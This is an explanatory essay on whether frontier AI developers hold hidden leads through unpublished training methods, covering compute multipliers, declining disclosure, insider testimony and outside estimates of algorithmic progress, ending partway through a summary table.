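# Unpublished algorithmic progress at frontier AI developers, and whether it creates hidden leads

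## The question and the measures it needs

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their models get better partly because the companies buy more computing power and partly because their researchers find ways to get more out of it. Outsiders can follow the buying fairly well through company accounts and the data centres themselves, but the research is harder to follow. Since about 2020 these companies have published less and less about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders have to estimate how fast the methods are improving from papers that may be out of date and from models whose makers no longer explain them.

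Suppose two developers own the same number of the same chips, and one has a secret training method that halves the computation needed for a given result. How large is its advantage, how long does it last, and could an outsider see it? Describing the advantage as a factor of two is incomplete without saying what quantity the factor applies to. How long it lasts depends on when the rival finds the method, hears about it, develops something equally good, or buys more chips instead. A strong new model would give an outsider only weak evidence of a secret method, because a large enough training run with ordinary methods could have produced the same model. If the developer kept the model for its own use, the outsider would have no evidence.

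According to *Compute Multipliers* (2023), a blog post by the machine-learning researcher James Betker, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei brought up such advantages in interviews about information security and counted them among his company's most valuable secrets.

### Compute, multipliers and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a common approximation for it:

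C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments processed in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Algorithmic progress is any change in method, architecture or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since a cleaner dataset counts too. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses "software progress" instead for that reason. The definition holds capability fixed, but in practice developers rarely reduce their training compute. They use as much as before, or more, and get a better model.

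A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for a given result. In Amodei's example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), if a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks used to cost $10 million to train, a 2x multiplier cuts that to $5 million. Betker argues that a 20% gain in efficiency is slightly better than 20% more chips, because a larger cluster loses some speed to communication between chips. In his example, 20% more chips might give only 18% more speed. At $25,000 a chip, a 5% gain in efficiency is worth about $5 million to a company with 4,000 chips.

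Multipliers combine by multiplication. Say that a developer's reference method needs 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain capability. A change to the architecture gives a 2x multiplier, and the requirement drops to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Better filtering of the training data gives another 1.2x, and it drops to 1.0 × 10²⁵. Together the two changes are worth 2 × 1.2 = 2.4x. (Amodei would class the larger of them as medium-sized and the smaller as routine.)

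If the developer keeps both improvements and still spends the original 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it gets a model that would have taken 2.4 times as much compute under the old method, or 5.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This larger figure is its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress relative to a reference method. The figure means little without knowing the reference method, but the ratio between two developers at the same date is the same for any reference method applied to both. In the opening example, the two companies have equal training compute, but one has twice the effective compute of the other.

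A twofold lead in efficiency can be converted into time. If the rival's own methods improve by a factor of g each year, it reaches the leader's present efficiency after log(2)/log(g) years. With g = 4, a round number within the several-fold yearly gains that outside estimates suggest, that is six months. The leader will have moved on by then, so the rival is six months behind but will not necessarily catch up.

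Multiplying the gains from separate techniques assumes that the gains do not overlap and that each multiplier is the same at every scale. Two techniques that remove the same waste will together give less than the product of their separate multipliers, so multiplying a list of published gains can overstate the total. Multipliers can also change with scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a constant multiplier shifts the whole line left by a fixed distance. A scale-dependent innovation, one whose compute multiplier grows as training compute grows, makes the line steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines, among other questions, whether efficiency gains hold across scales. This matters for secrecy because an outsider with a small budget might test a method, find a multiplier of 1.3x and consider it unimportant,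 while a frontier developer gets 3x from the same method in a run many thousands of times larger.

### What a developer can hide

A hidden lead is an advantage in methods or unreleased models that outsiders cannot see from papers or released products. The common term "secret algorithms" is too narrow, because a developer can withhold at least four different things, and they leak in different ways.

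The most obvious kind of unpublished progress is a method that no outsider has read about, such as an architecture, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) or a training schedule. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers of the public version can learn roughly what kind of thing Anthropic withheld, but they could not rebuild it.

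A method can also be public while its successful use at scale is not. Many published methods have improved a small model in an experiment, but most will never matter. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for the observation that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A developer that has paid for large-scale tests knows which ideas still worked and which to drop, though all of them might have been published years ago. This kind of secret can be very easy to lose, since a rival may need only to hear that a certain old idea works at scale.

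Private data is nearly the opposite case. A company may license text, pay specialists to write worked solutions, generate synthetic examples with its own models, or build simulated tasks in which a model learns by practice. The general method may be common knowledge, and an engineer who changes employers can explain it in an afternoon, but the new employer still has to spend money and months rebuilding the dataset. Better data still counts as algorithmic progress under the definition above, and estimates of efficiency include its effect even if no one invented an algorithm.

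Lastly, a developer may have an unreleased model. Methods, data and compute all contribute to a model, so it may be better only because its training run was bigger. METR's assessment covered several unreleased models; The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026, and a fourth that dates from 2022. A model in internal use can write code and generate training data for its successor, so a lead in models can turn into a lead in methods. Releasing the model shows what it can do but may reveal almost nothing about how the developer made it.

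### The gap, its growth and its unevenness

The private-public gap is the ratio of the best efficiency a developer has reached internally to the best that published methods allow at the same date. If the most efficient published method needs 10²⁵ FLOP for some capability and a developer can achieve the same capability with 5 × 10²⁴, the gap is 2. Read strictly, this definition leaves out one of the secrets just described, knowing which published methods to choose. A developer with only that knowledge has a gap of 1 but may still be well ahead of developers that have to guess.

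The gap depends on the diffusion lag, the time from a method's first successful internal use to its use by outsiders. If private and public efficiency both improve by a factor g each year, and everything reaches the public after L years, the gap settles at g to the power L. With g = 4, a six-month lag gives a gap of 2 and a one-year lag gives a gap of 4. Real methods take different amounts of time to reach outsiders, so this formula gives only a rough sense of the gap's size.

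The size of the gap and whether it is growing are separate questions, though people arguing about secrecy tend to conflate them. Suppose private efficiency stays at twice public efficiency. An outsider who studies only published methods will underestimate the frontier's level but estimate its rate of progress correctly, because private and public efficiency rise in parallel. Now suppose private efficiency improves 4x a year and public efficiency 3x. The gap then widens by a third each year, from 2 to about 4.7 after three years, and the outsider underestimates the rate of progress too. So evidence that companies hold many secrets today does not by itself show that public estimates of the *rate* of progress are too low. That would require evidence that the companies hold more than they used to, measured in compute rather than in the number of papers they decline to write.

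Third, some developers have better methods and data than others, and the order may change. Statistical work on the whole field often treats all developers as equally good at any given date. The Epoch AI essay calls this assumption "clearly false", although an earlier paper by the same author made it. How the order changes depends on whether progress is lumpy, meaning that a few large gains account for much of the total. A developer can improve 4x in a year through eight gains of about 1.19x each, or through one gain of 3x and several small ones that combine to 1.33x. In the second case, a rival that was level one day could be a factor of three behind the next, with no warning in the trend.

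Smooth progress across the field need not mean that each developer progresses smoothly. This matters to the long-running dispute over whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden, because people who expect it to be gradual can point to smooth curves for the whole field and infer that no single developer is likely to leap far ahead. Suppose each of twelve developers stands still for two years at a time and then makes a 4x gain, with the jumps spaced two months apart. The geometric mean across the field rises by about 12% every two months and doubles every year, which looks smooth even though none of the twelve progresses that way. Twelve developers that all improved steadily would produce nearly the same curve, so finding out whether developers improve steadily or in jumps requires looking at them separately.

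### Distillation, reasoning training and capability indices

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Efficiency measures usually count only the student's training run and leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress even though a good part of it comes from the teacher's training. Distillation also doesn't replace progress in training stronger models. A developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP can distil that model into a cheaper one, but distillation does not give it a way to use another 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a more capable model.

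A rival can close some of the gap with a leader without learning the leader's methods by using distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Outsiders cannot distill an unreleased model because they lack access to its outputs, but its developer can use a large internal model to train the smaller one it sells.

Developers add reasoning training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Amodei puts changes like this in a separate category from ordinary multipliers, because they alter what developers scale up, and early on a small amount of spending on the new stage produces a large gain.

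The apparent size of an algorithmic gain depends on the measure used. One traditional measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token; lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Someone who tracked only pretraining losses would therefore have missed the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning.

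Tests of what models can do have their own weakness, which is that they wear out. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) that separates good models from bad ones this year may give every new model nearly full marks the next. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit a simple equation to a large table of results:

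score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model one unit below it about 27%. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

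The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Even old models' scores can shift slightly as new results come in.

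The index has several limitations for studying hidden leads. It measures capability but not training compute, so judging efficiency from a high score requires a separate compute estimate, which is often missing for the leading commercial models. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) may do so more aggressively. If they do, the gap between open and proprietary models is larger than the scores suggest. Unreleased models appear in the public index only if someone tests them and publishes the results. Anthropic computes its own version for internal models, but the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that this version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

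## What developers withhold, and what insiders say about it

Frontier developers used to publish most of what a rival would need to rebuild their models. One can see how much of this they still publish by checking the documents released with successive models for five items: the architecture, parameter count, training data, training compute and optimiser.

### Five items, from GPT-3 to the present

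*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, gave all five. Readers could check the figures against each other, since 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP and OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³. But OpenAI identified two collections of books only by the labels Books1 and Books2, and it did not publish the trained model. The settings alone were still useful to others. The volunteer group EleutherAI based the settings of its 20-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for good ones.

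DeepMind was about as open two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on its Chinchilla model. The paper also reported a finding more valuable than the settings of one model: developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind had trained over 400 models to learn how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, had a quarter of the parameters, and did better on most tests. Any rival could apply the finding to its next training run without repeating the experiments.

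In March 2023 OpenAI stopped publishing most details of how it built its leading models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models since 2017) trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. OpenAI left out nearly all other details, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

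| | GPT-3 (2020) | Chinchilla (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, widths and attention heads for eight model sizes | Layers, widths and attention heads | "Transformer", no dimensions |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | 300 billion tokens, five sources with their shares | 1.4 trillion tokens, six sources with their shares | Public and licensed, no amounts |
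| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | About 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Optimiser | Adam, with settings | AdamW, with settings | Withheld |

OpenAI did disclose that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals could learn from this that such predictions were possible, which was useful, but not how OpenAI had made its training regular enough for them to work.

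Leading models now usually come with a system card, which covers safety tests and behaviour more than how the model was built. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is over a hundred pages long. It lists the kinds of training data used (public web pages, non-public data from third parties, contractors' work, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and synthetic text) but not the amounts, and it gives no parameter count, compute figure or optimiser. Documentation has therefore grown, but it now contains almost nothing that would help a rival. OpenAI's 2026 release of its training losses is a partial exception.

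According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released very compute-intensive models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably more because some developers stopped reporting them than because models stopped growing. Developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without training code, and four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size.

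A secret method is harder to detect when a developer doesn't report how much compute it used. Epoch AI then tries to estimate the compute from the hardware or the architecture. If that fails, Stanford HAI explains in a footnote, Epoch can infer it from benchmark results by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. A developer with a secret 2x multiplier would then appear to have used twice as much compute as it did.

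### Google's publication rules

Google's researchers published the Transformer, but in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that from then on the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported this in May 2023, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting.

Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its limits on publishing research. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), citing the same report, adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that certain papers had to wait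 six months.

Google's six-month embargo is one of the few figures available for a deliberate delay, and it matches the lag that gave a twofold gap in the earlier example. But the embargo covers only certain papers, and the actual lag can be longer, because a team may use a method for a long time before writing a paper about it, and some papers are never published. The lag can also be shorter, because people change jobs and talk, so a rival can learn of a method before the paper appears. The embargo shows that Google thinks a six-month delay is worth having, but it does not show how large the gap is.

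Not every withheld paper contains a method, either. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such work would be little help to a competitor trying to train a better model. A fall in the number of published papers would therefore reflect commercial secrets like these as well as withheld methods.

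Google was not the only company withholding research. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that leading firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic told Albergotti that it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, said that big companies still published plenty of AI papers, but that those papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Albergotti called Meta the lone outlier, but the next year Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, an omission that Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) criticized.

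### Transparency scores

The most systematic attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the three averages should not be read as a rise followed by a collapse. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

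Comparing the same companies in 2024 and 2025 is more informative, though the new criteria still affect the scores. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Their mean loss was about 8 points, while the overall average fell by 18. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and stricter marking is unlikely to explain drops that large. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

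Even a perfectly consistent index of this kind would reveal little about algorithmic secrets. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, about seven cover information that would teach a rival how to train a model: three on training stages, objectives and code, three on how the company processes its data, and one on the detailed architecture. Others cover water use, government contracts and protection for whistleblowers. These are worth asking about, but a company could answer them all without revealing a single compute multiplier.

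IBM, which is not counted among the frontier developers, earned the highest score in the index's history, 95. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored badly, and Wan and colleagues class it as relatively opaque, but it has published more useful engineering than most companies that scored better. Its papers contained methods that competitors took very seriously. Amodei called such innovations "genuine and impressive", and singled out DeepSeek's handling of the key-value cache (the store of intermediate results that a model reuses as it generates text) and its use of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

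### Amodei on the size of the secrets

A count also gives every secret the same weight, which is a serious error if Amodei is right about their sizes. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium-sized (about 2x), and occasionally very large (about 10x). One 10x gain is worth about thirteen 1.2x gains (1.2^12.6 ≈ 10). A company that published a dozen 1.2x improvements and kept one 10x improvement secret would look open by any count of papers, even though it had withheld more than half of its progress.

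Amodei also guessed that algorithmic progress in early 2025 was worth "maybe ~4x/year". A team he led at OpenAI had estimated in 2020 that it was worth about 1.68x a year, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. He noted that the older one left out hardware and engineering efficiency, and he counted new generations of hardware among the things that shift the cost curve, so his 4x may include hardware gains. If, for illustration, cheaper hardware contributed 1.35x a year, the remainder would be about 3x.

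At 4x a year, two medium-sized gains would account for a full year of progress, and a single 10x gain would account for twenty months. So either a company finds very large gains only every several years, or those gains lose much of their value by the time they are built into a finished model. One 10x gain every five years, fully realised, would contribute 1.58x a year, and ordinary improvements would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. Progress would then be quite uneven, but Amodei gave no dates or examples that would let an outsider estimate how often "once in a while" is.

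He also did not say whether the companies find the same multipliers. If five developers each discover the same 2x improvement within a few months, none has much of a lead over the others, even if the public doesn't know about the improvement. He hinted that their discoveries might overlap when he wrote that American and Chinese companies would soon use the innovations in DeepSeek's model, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them".

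### Secrets in a few lines of code

Anthropic treats these methods as valuable. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the company tells people about a given compute multiplier only if they need to know it, so that very few employees could leak all of them, even though many could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence services divide up information.

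These compartments also limit what most insiders can say. An engineer who works on one multiplier may know exactly what it does in tests but not how all the company's multipliers together compare with published methods. The people who could make that comparison are mostly executives and senior researchers, who have the most reason to be careful or to exaggerate.

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said, "There are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. According to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, he was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets, and he wanted the American government to help prevent it.

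A secret can be worth $100 million without greatly improving efficiency. A company that spends $2 billion on training would save $100 million with an efficiency gain of about 1.05x, which is smaller than the gains Amodei calls small. A company that spends $200 million would need a 2x gain to save as much. As training budgets rise, smaller and smaller improvements become worth $100 million, so Amodei's remark is compatible with a very modest lead in efficiency.

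An algorithmic secret can be a few lines of code, which are easy to memorise and carry to a new job, whereas a trained model is an enormous file that a company can keep on guarded servers. RAND, the research organisation, found in a report on protecting "algorithmic insights" that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain than a model's weights. The secrets that are easiest to describe may reach other developers soonest, however much they saved the company that found them.

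### Aschenbrenner's larger claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, went much further than Amodei in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published that June. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.2x a year, or half an order of magnitude. He expected American developers to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default, and he thought that if they could protect their secrets, the advantage might easily be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute.

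Aschenbrenner's range of 10x to 100x follows almost directly from his assumptions. At 3.2x a year, a two-year lead is worth 10x and a four-year lead is worth 100x. But his own account of the industry's security is evidence against leads that long, at least for the period he had seen. He described companies with hardly any internal barriers, where thousands of people had access to important secrets and staff gossiped about them at parties in San Francisco. Methods that leak that easily do not stay private for four years. He knew this, and used the range to argue that the companies should tighten their security. Readers sometimes mistake it for a measurement of the gap between private and public methods in 2024.

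Aschenbrenner's other prediction bears more directly on hidden leads. He wrote that developers had until recently published their best techniques, so they had all been doing roughly the same thing. Now that the key ideas were becoming proprietary, he expected developers to diverge. One that looked level with the leaders could get stuck while another made a breakthrough and raced ahead. He was thinking particularly of the shortage of good training text, which he expected some companies to overcome before others. Secrecy could plausibly have this effect, because rivals that cannot read each other's papers will duplicate less of each other's progress. But this was a forecast, and he gave no figures on how far apart the companies already were.

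### How far to trust the testimony

Amodei and Aschenbrenner had seen internal results that almost no outsider has, so their claims deserve attention. Both also had something to gain. Investors value Amodei's company, Anthropic, partly for knowledge that others lack, and he was asking the government for export controls and protection against spies. Anthropic later gave a similar competitive reason for redacting METR's report. Aschenbrenner wanted the state to treat algorithmic secrets as a matter of national security, and he founded an investment firm to bet on rapid progress.

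In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei had an incentive to estimate normal progress high, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's cheap model was nothing out of the ordinary. He reasoned that progress of 4x a year would make a model 3 to 4 times cheaper than the American models of the year before, and that DeepSeek-V3 was perhaps 2x worse than those models, so a cost about 8 times lower would be on trend. At 2x a year, the same reasoning would give a cost only about 4 times lower, and DeepSeek would have looked well ahead of schedule. This incentive is a reason not to treat 4x as a measurement, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong, and he may have written the essay because he believed it.

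There is also a technical reason for caution. Researchers usually measure a multiplier in small runs, because nobody can afford to train a full-sized model for every idea, and these runs can understate or overstate the gain at full scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use. It seemed to offer little benefit when Google introduced it in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models that were not short of memory, but it became important as models grew. Other gains shrink at larger scale, as Paino said of his experience at OpenAI.

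Selection makes shrinkage more likely. Suppose a company tests fifty ideas that do nothing, and its small experiments have a random error of 5%. The best of the fifty will appear to give an improvement of about 11%. A careful company repeats its tests at larger scales before it adopts anything, and frontier developers surely do, with mid-sized experiments that would count as very large anywhere else. But Amodei didn't specify whether his 1.2x, 2x and 10x are first results or what survived in finished models, and the difference matters.

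Others in the industry have played down the companies' advantage. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models, and wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". His evidence was how quickly outsiders had adapted Meta's LLaMA model. But adapting a finished model is much easier than training a better one from scratch, so the memo is weak evidence about pretraining methods. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti in 2024 that most of the largest and most successful companies were "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia". Albrecht was an outside competitor, and a company can build on public ideas and still have a private advantage in using them.

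Published methods can produce strong models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth of the parameters, and credits careful data selection and cleaning. But in the same report's chart of results on a 2025 mathematics contest, OLMo 3 scored 78%, while the leading proprietary models all scored above 90%. Having fewer parameters also doesn't mean that OLMo used proportionally less training compute.

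Betker, whose post on compute multipliers came up earlier, was working at OpenAI when he argued in another 2023 post that a model's behaviour depends almost entirely on its dataset. He had found that very different architectures, given enough training, converge on much the same result. Secret algorithms could still matter on this view, because he allowed that architectures and optimisers affect how efficiently a model reaches that result, which is what a compute multiplier measures. But his claim suggests that much of any lasting private lead consists of data.

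Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that OpenAI was good at finding many small wins and multiplying them together, and that what looked from outside like a single leap to GPT-4 was really hundreds of complicated things. A hundred gains of 1% multiply to 2.7x. If most private progress works this way, a developer can have a substantial lead without a major discovery. That lead should grow gradually and be tedious to copy, because a rival that learned one of the hundred improvements from a spy or a new recruit would gain only 1%. Amodei's occasional 10x gain, by contrast, would arrive suddenly, and a single departing employee might be able to take it to a rival.

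## How outside estimates are made, and how secrecy biases them

Amodei gave no checkable data for his figure of about 4x a year. To produce a figure that can be checked, outsiders collect each model's training compute, capability score and release date, then work out how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. Release dates are public, and anyone with access to a model can test it, so secrecy affects the estimates mostly through missing compute figures.

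### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simpler of the two common methods starts with a chosen score on a test. A researcher lists the models that reach that score in order of release and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the compute of the remaining models against their release dates, with a logarithmic scale for compute, and fits a line whose slope gives the yearly gain in efficiency. If the lowest training compute among models that reach the score falls from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the gain is 10x.

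OpenAI's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year came from this method. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. They didn't have to rely on anyone else's compute figures because they trained the models themselves, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-5.

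Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the target score. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. Nearly all the gain looks algorithmic when the target is hard, because an old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

The highest recent figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He repeated the procedure at five-point intervals on the index and obtained twelve slopes, with a median of 16x a year.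 An average using weights he chose by judgement is 57x, which he rounded to 60x. His overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

The individual slopes vary enormously. At a score of 20, where eight record-holders span more than two years, the gain is 8.6x a year. At 45, where six span seven months, it is about 30,000x, which is implausibly fast for improvement in training methods. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, so the method counts the difference between two companies as a week's progress. In a more extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold gain is 5¹², or about 244 million times a year.

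A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the reader thought used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44x but the median hardly changed, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method unreliable, but used it to forecast that the compute needed to match one efficient DeepSeek model would fall by about 13x over the following year.

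Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows that the capability is achievable. A leader trying to reach a new capability has neither advantage, so its own methods could be improving much more slowly than a catch-up rate of 16x a year.

### Fitting capability to compute and date

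The other common method fits one equation to all the models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is error that no model can remove. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink. The researchers then added the date by replacing N and D with effective quantities:

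N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(c(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. A later model therefore behaves like a larger model trained on more data, even if its actual N and D are the same. Fitting the equation to real losses gives the growth rates a and c. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic progress raises effective compute at the rate a + c.

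The researchers collected over 400 models, but only about 231, dating from 2012 to 2023, had all the necessary information, including parameter count and dataset size. The models' losses were measured on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of about 1.8x to 6.4x. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation on updated data widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x. The estimate covers only pretraining through 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

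For more recent models, Ho and colleagues used their capability index instead of loss:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The slope was estimated from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b was calculated for every model, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. That yearly rise is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

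Most of the uncertainty is in the slope, k. LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 gives 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20x. Across the model families and their confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. OpenAI and Anthropic could work out the slopes for their own recipes, but because those recipes are secret, outsiders have to assume that Meta's slopes apply to everyone. If compute brings those companies more capability than it brought Meta, some of the gains from compute will be wrongly attributed to methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also argues that some innovations become more valuable with scale, in which case k itself would change.

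Ho and colleagues tried several alternative methods on much the same data, and the choice of method alone changed the central estimate more than sevenfold. Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7x a year. A plain regression on compute and date gave 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x. The fixed-score method gave estimates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the evidence. His best guess, after allowing for all stages of training, was about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He warned that the guess could change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". No later title on *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work, includes a newer yearly rate.

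| Estimate | Models and period | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | Fitted equation | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.4x (95%) |
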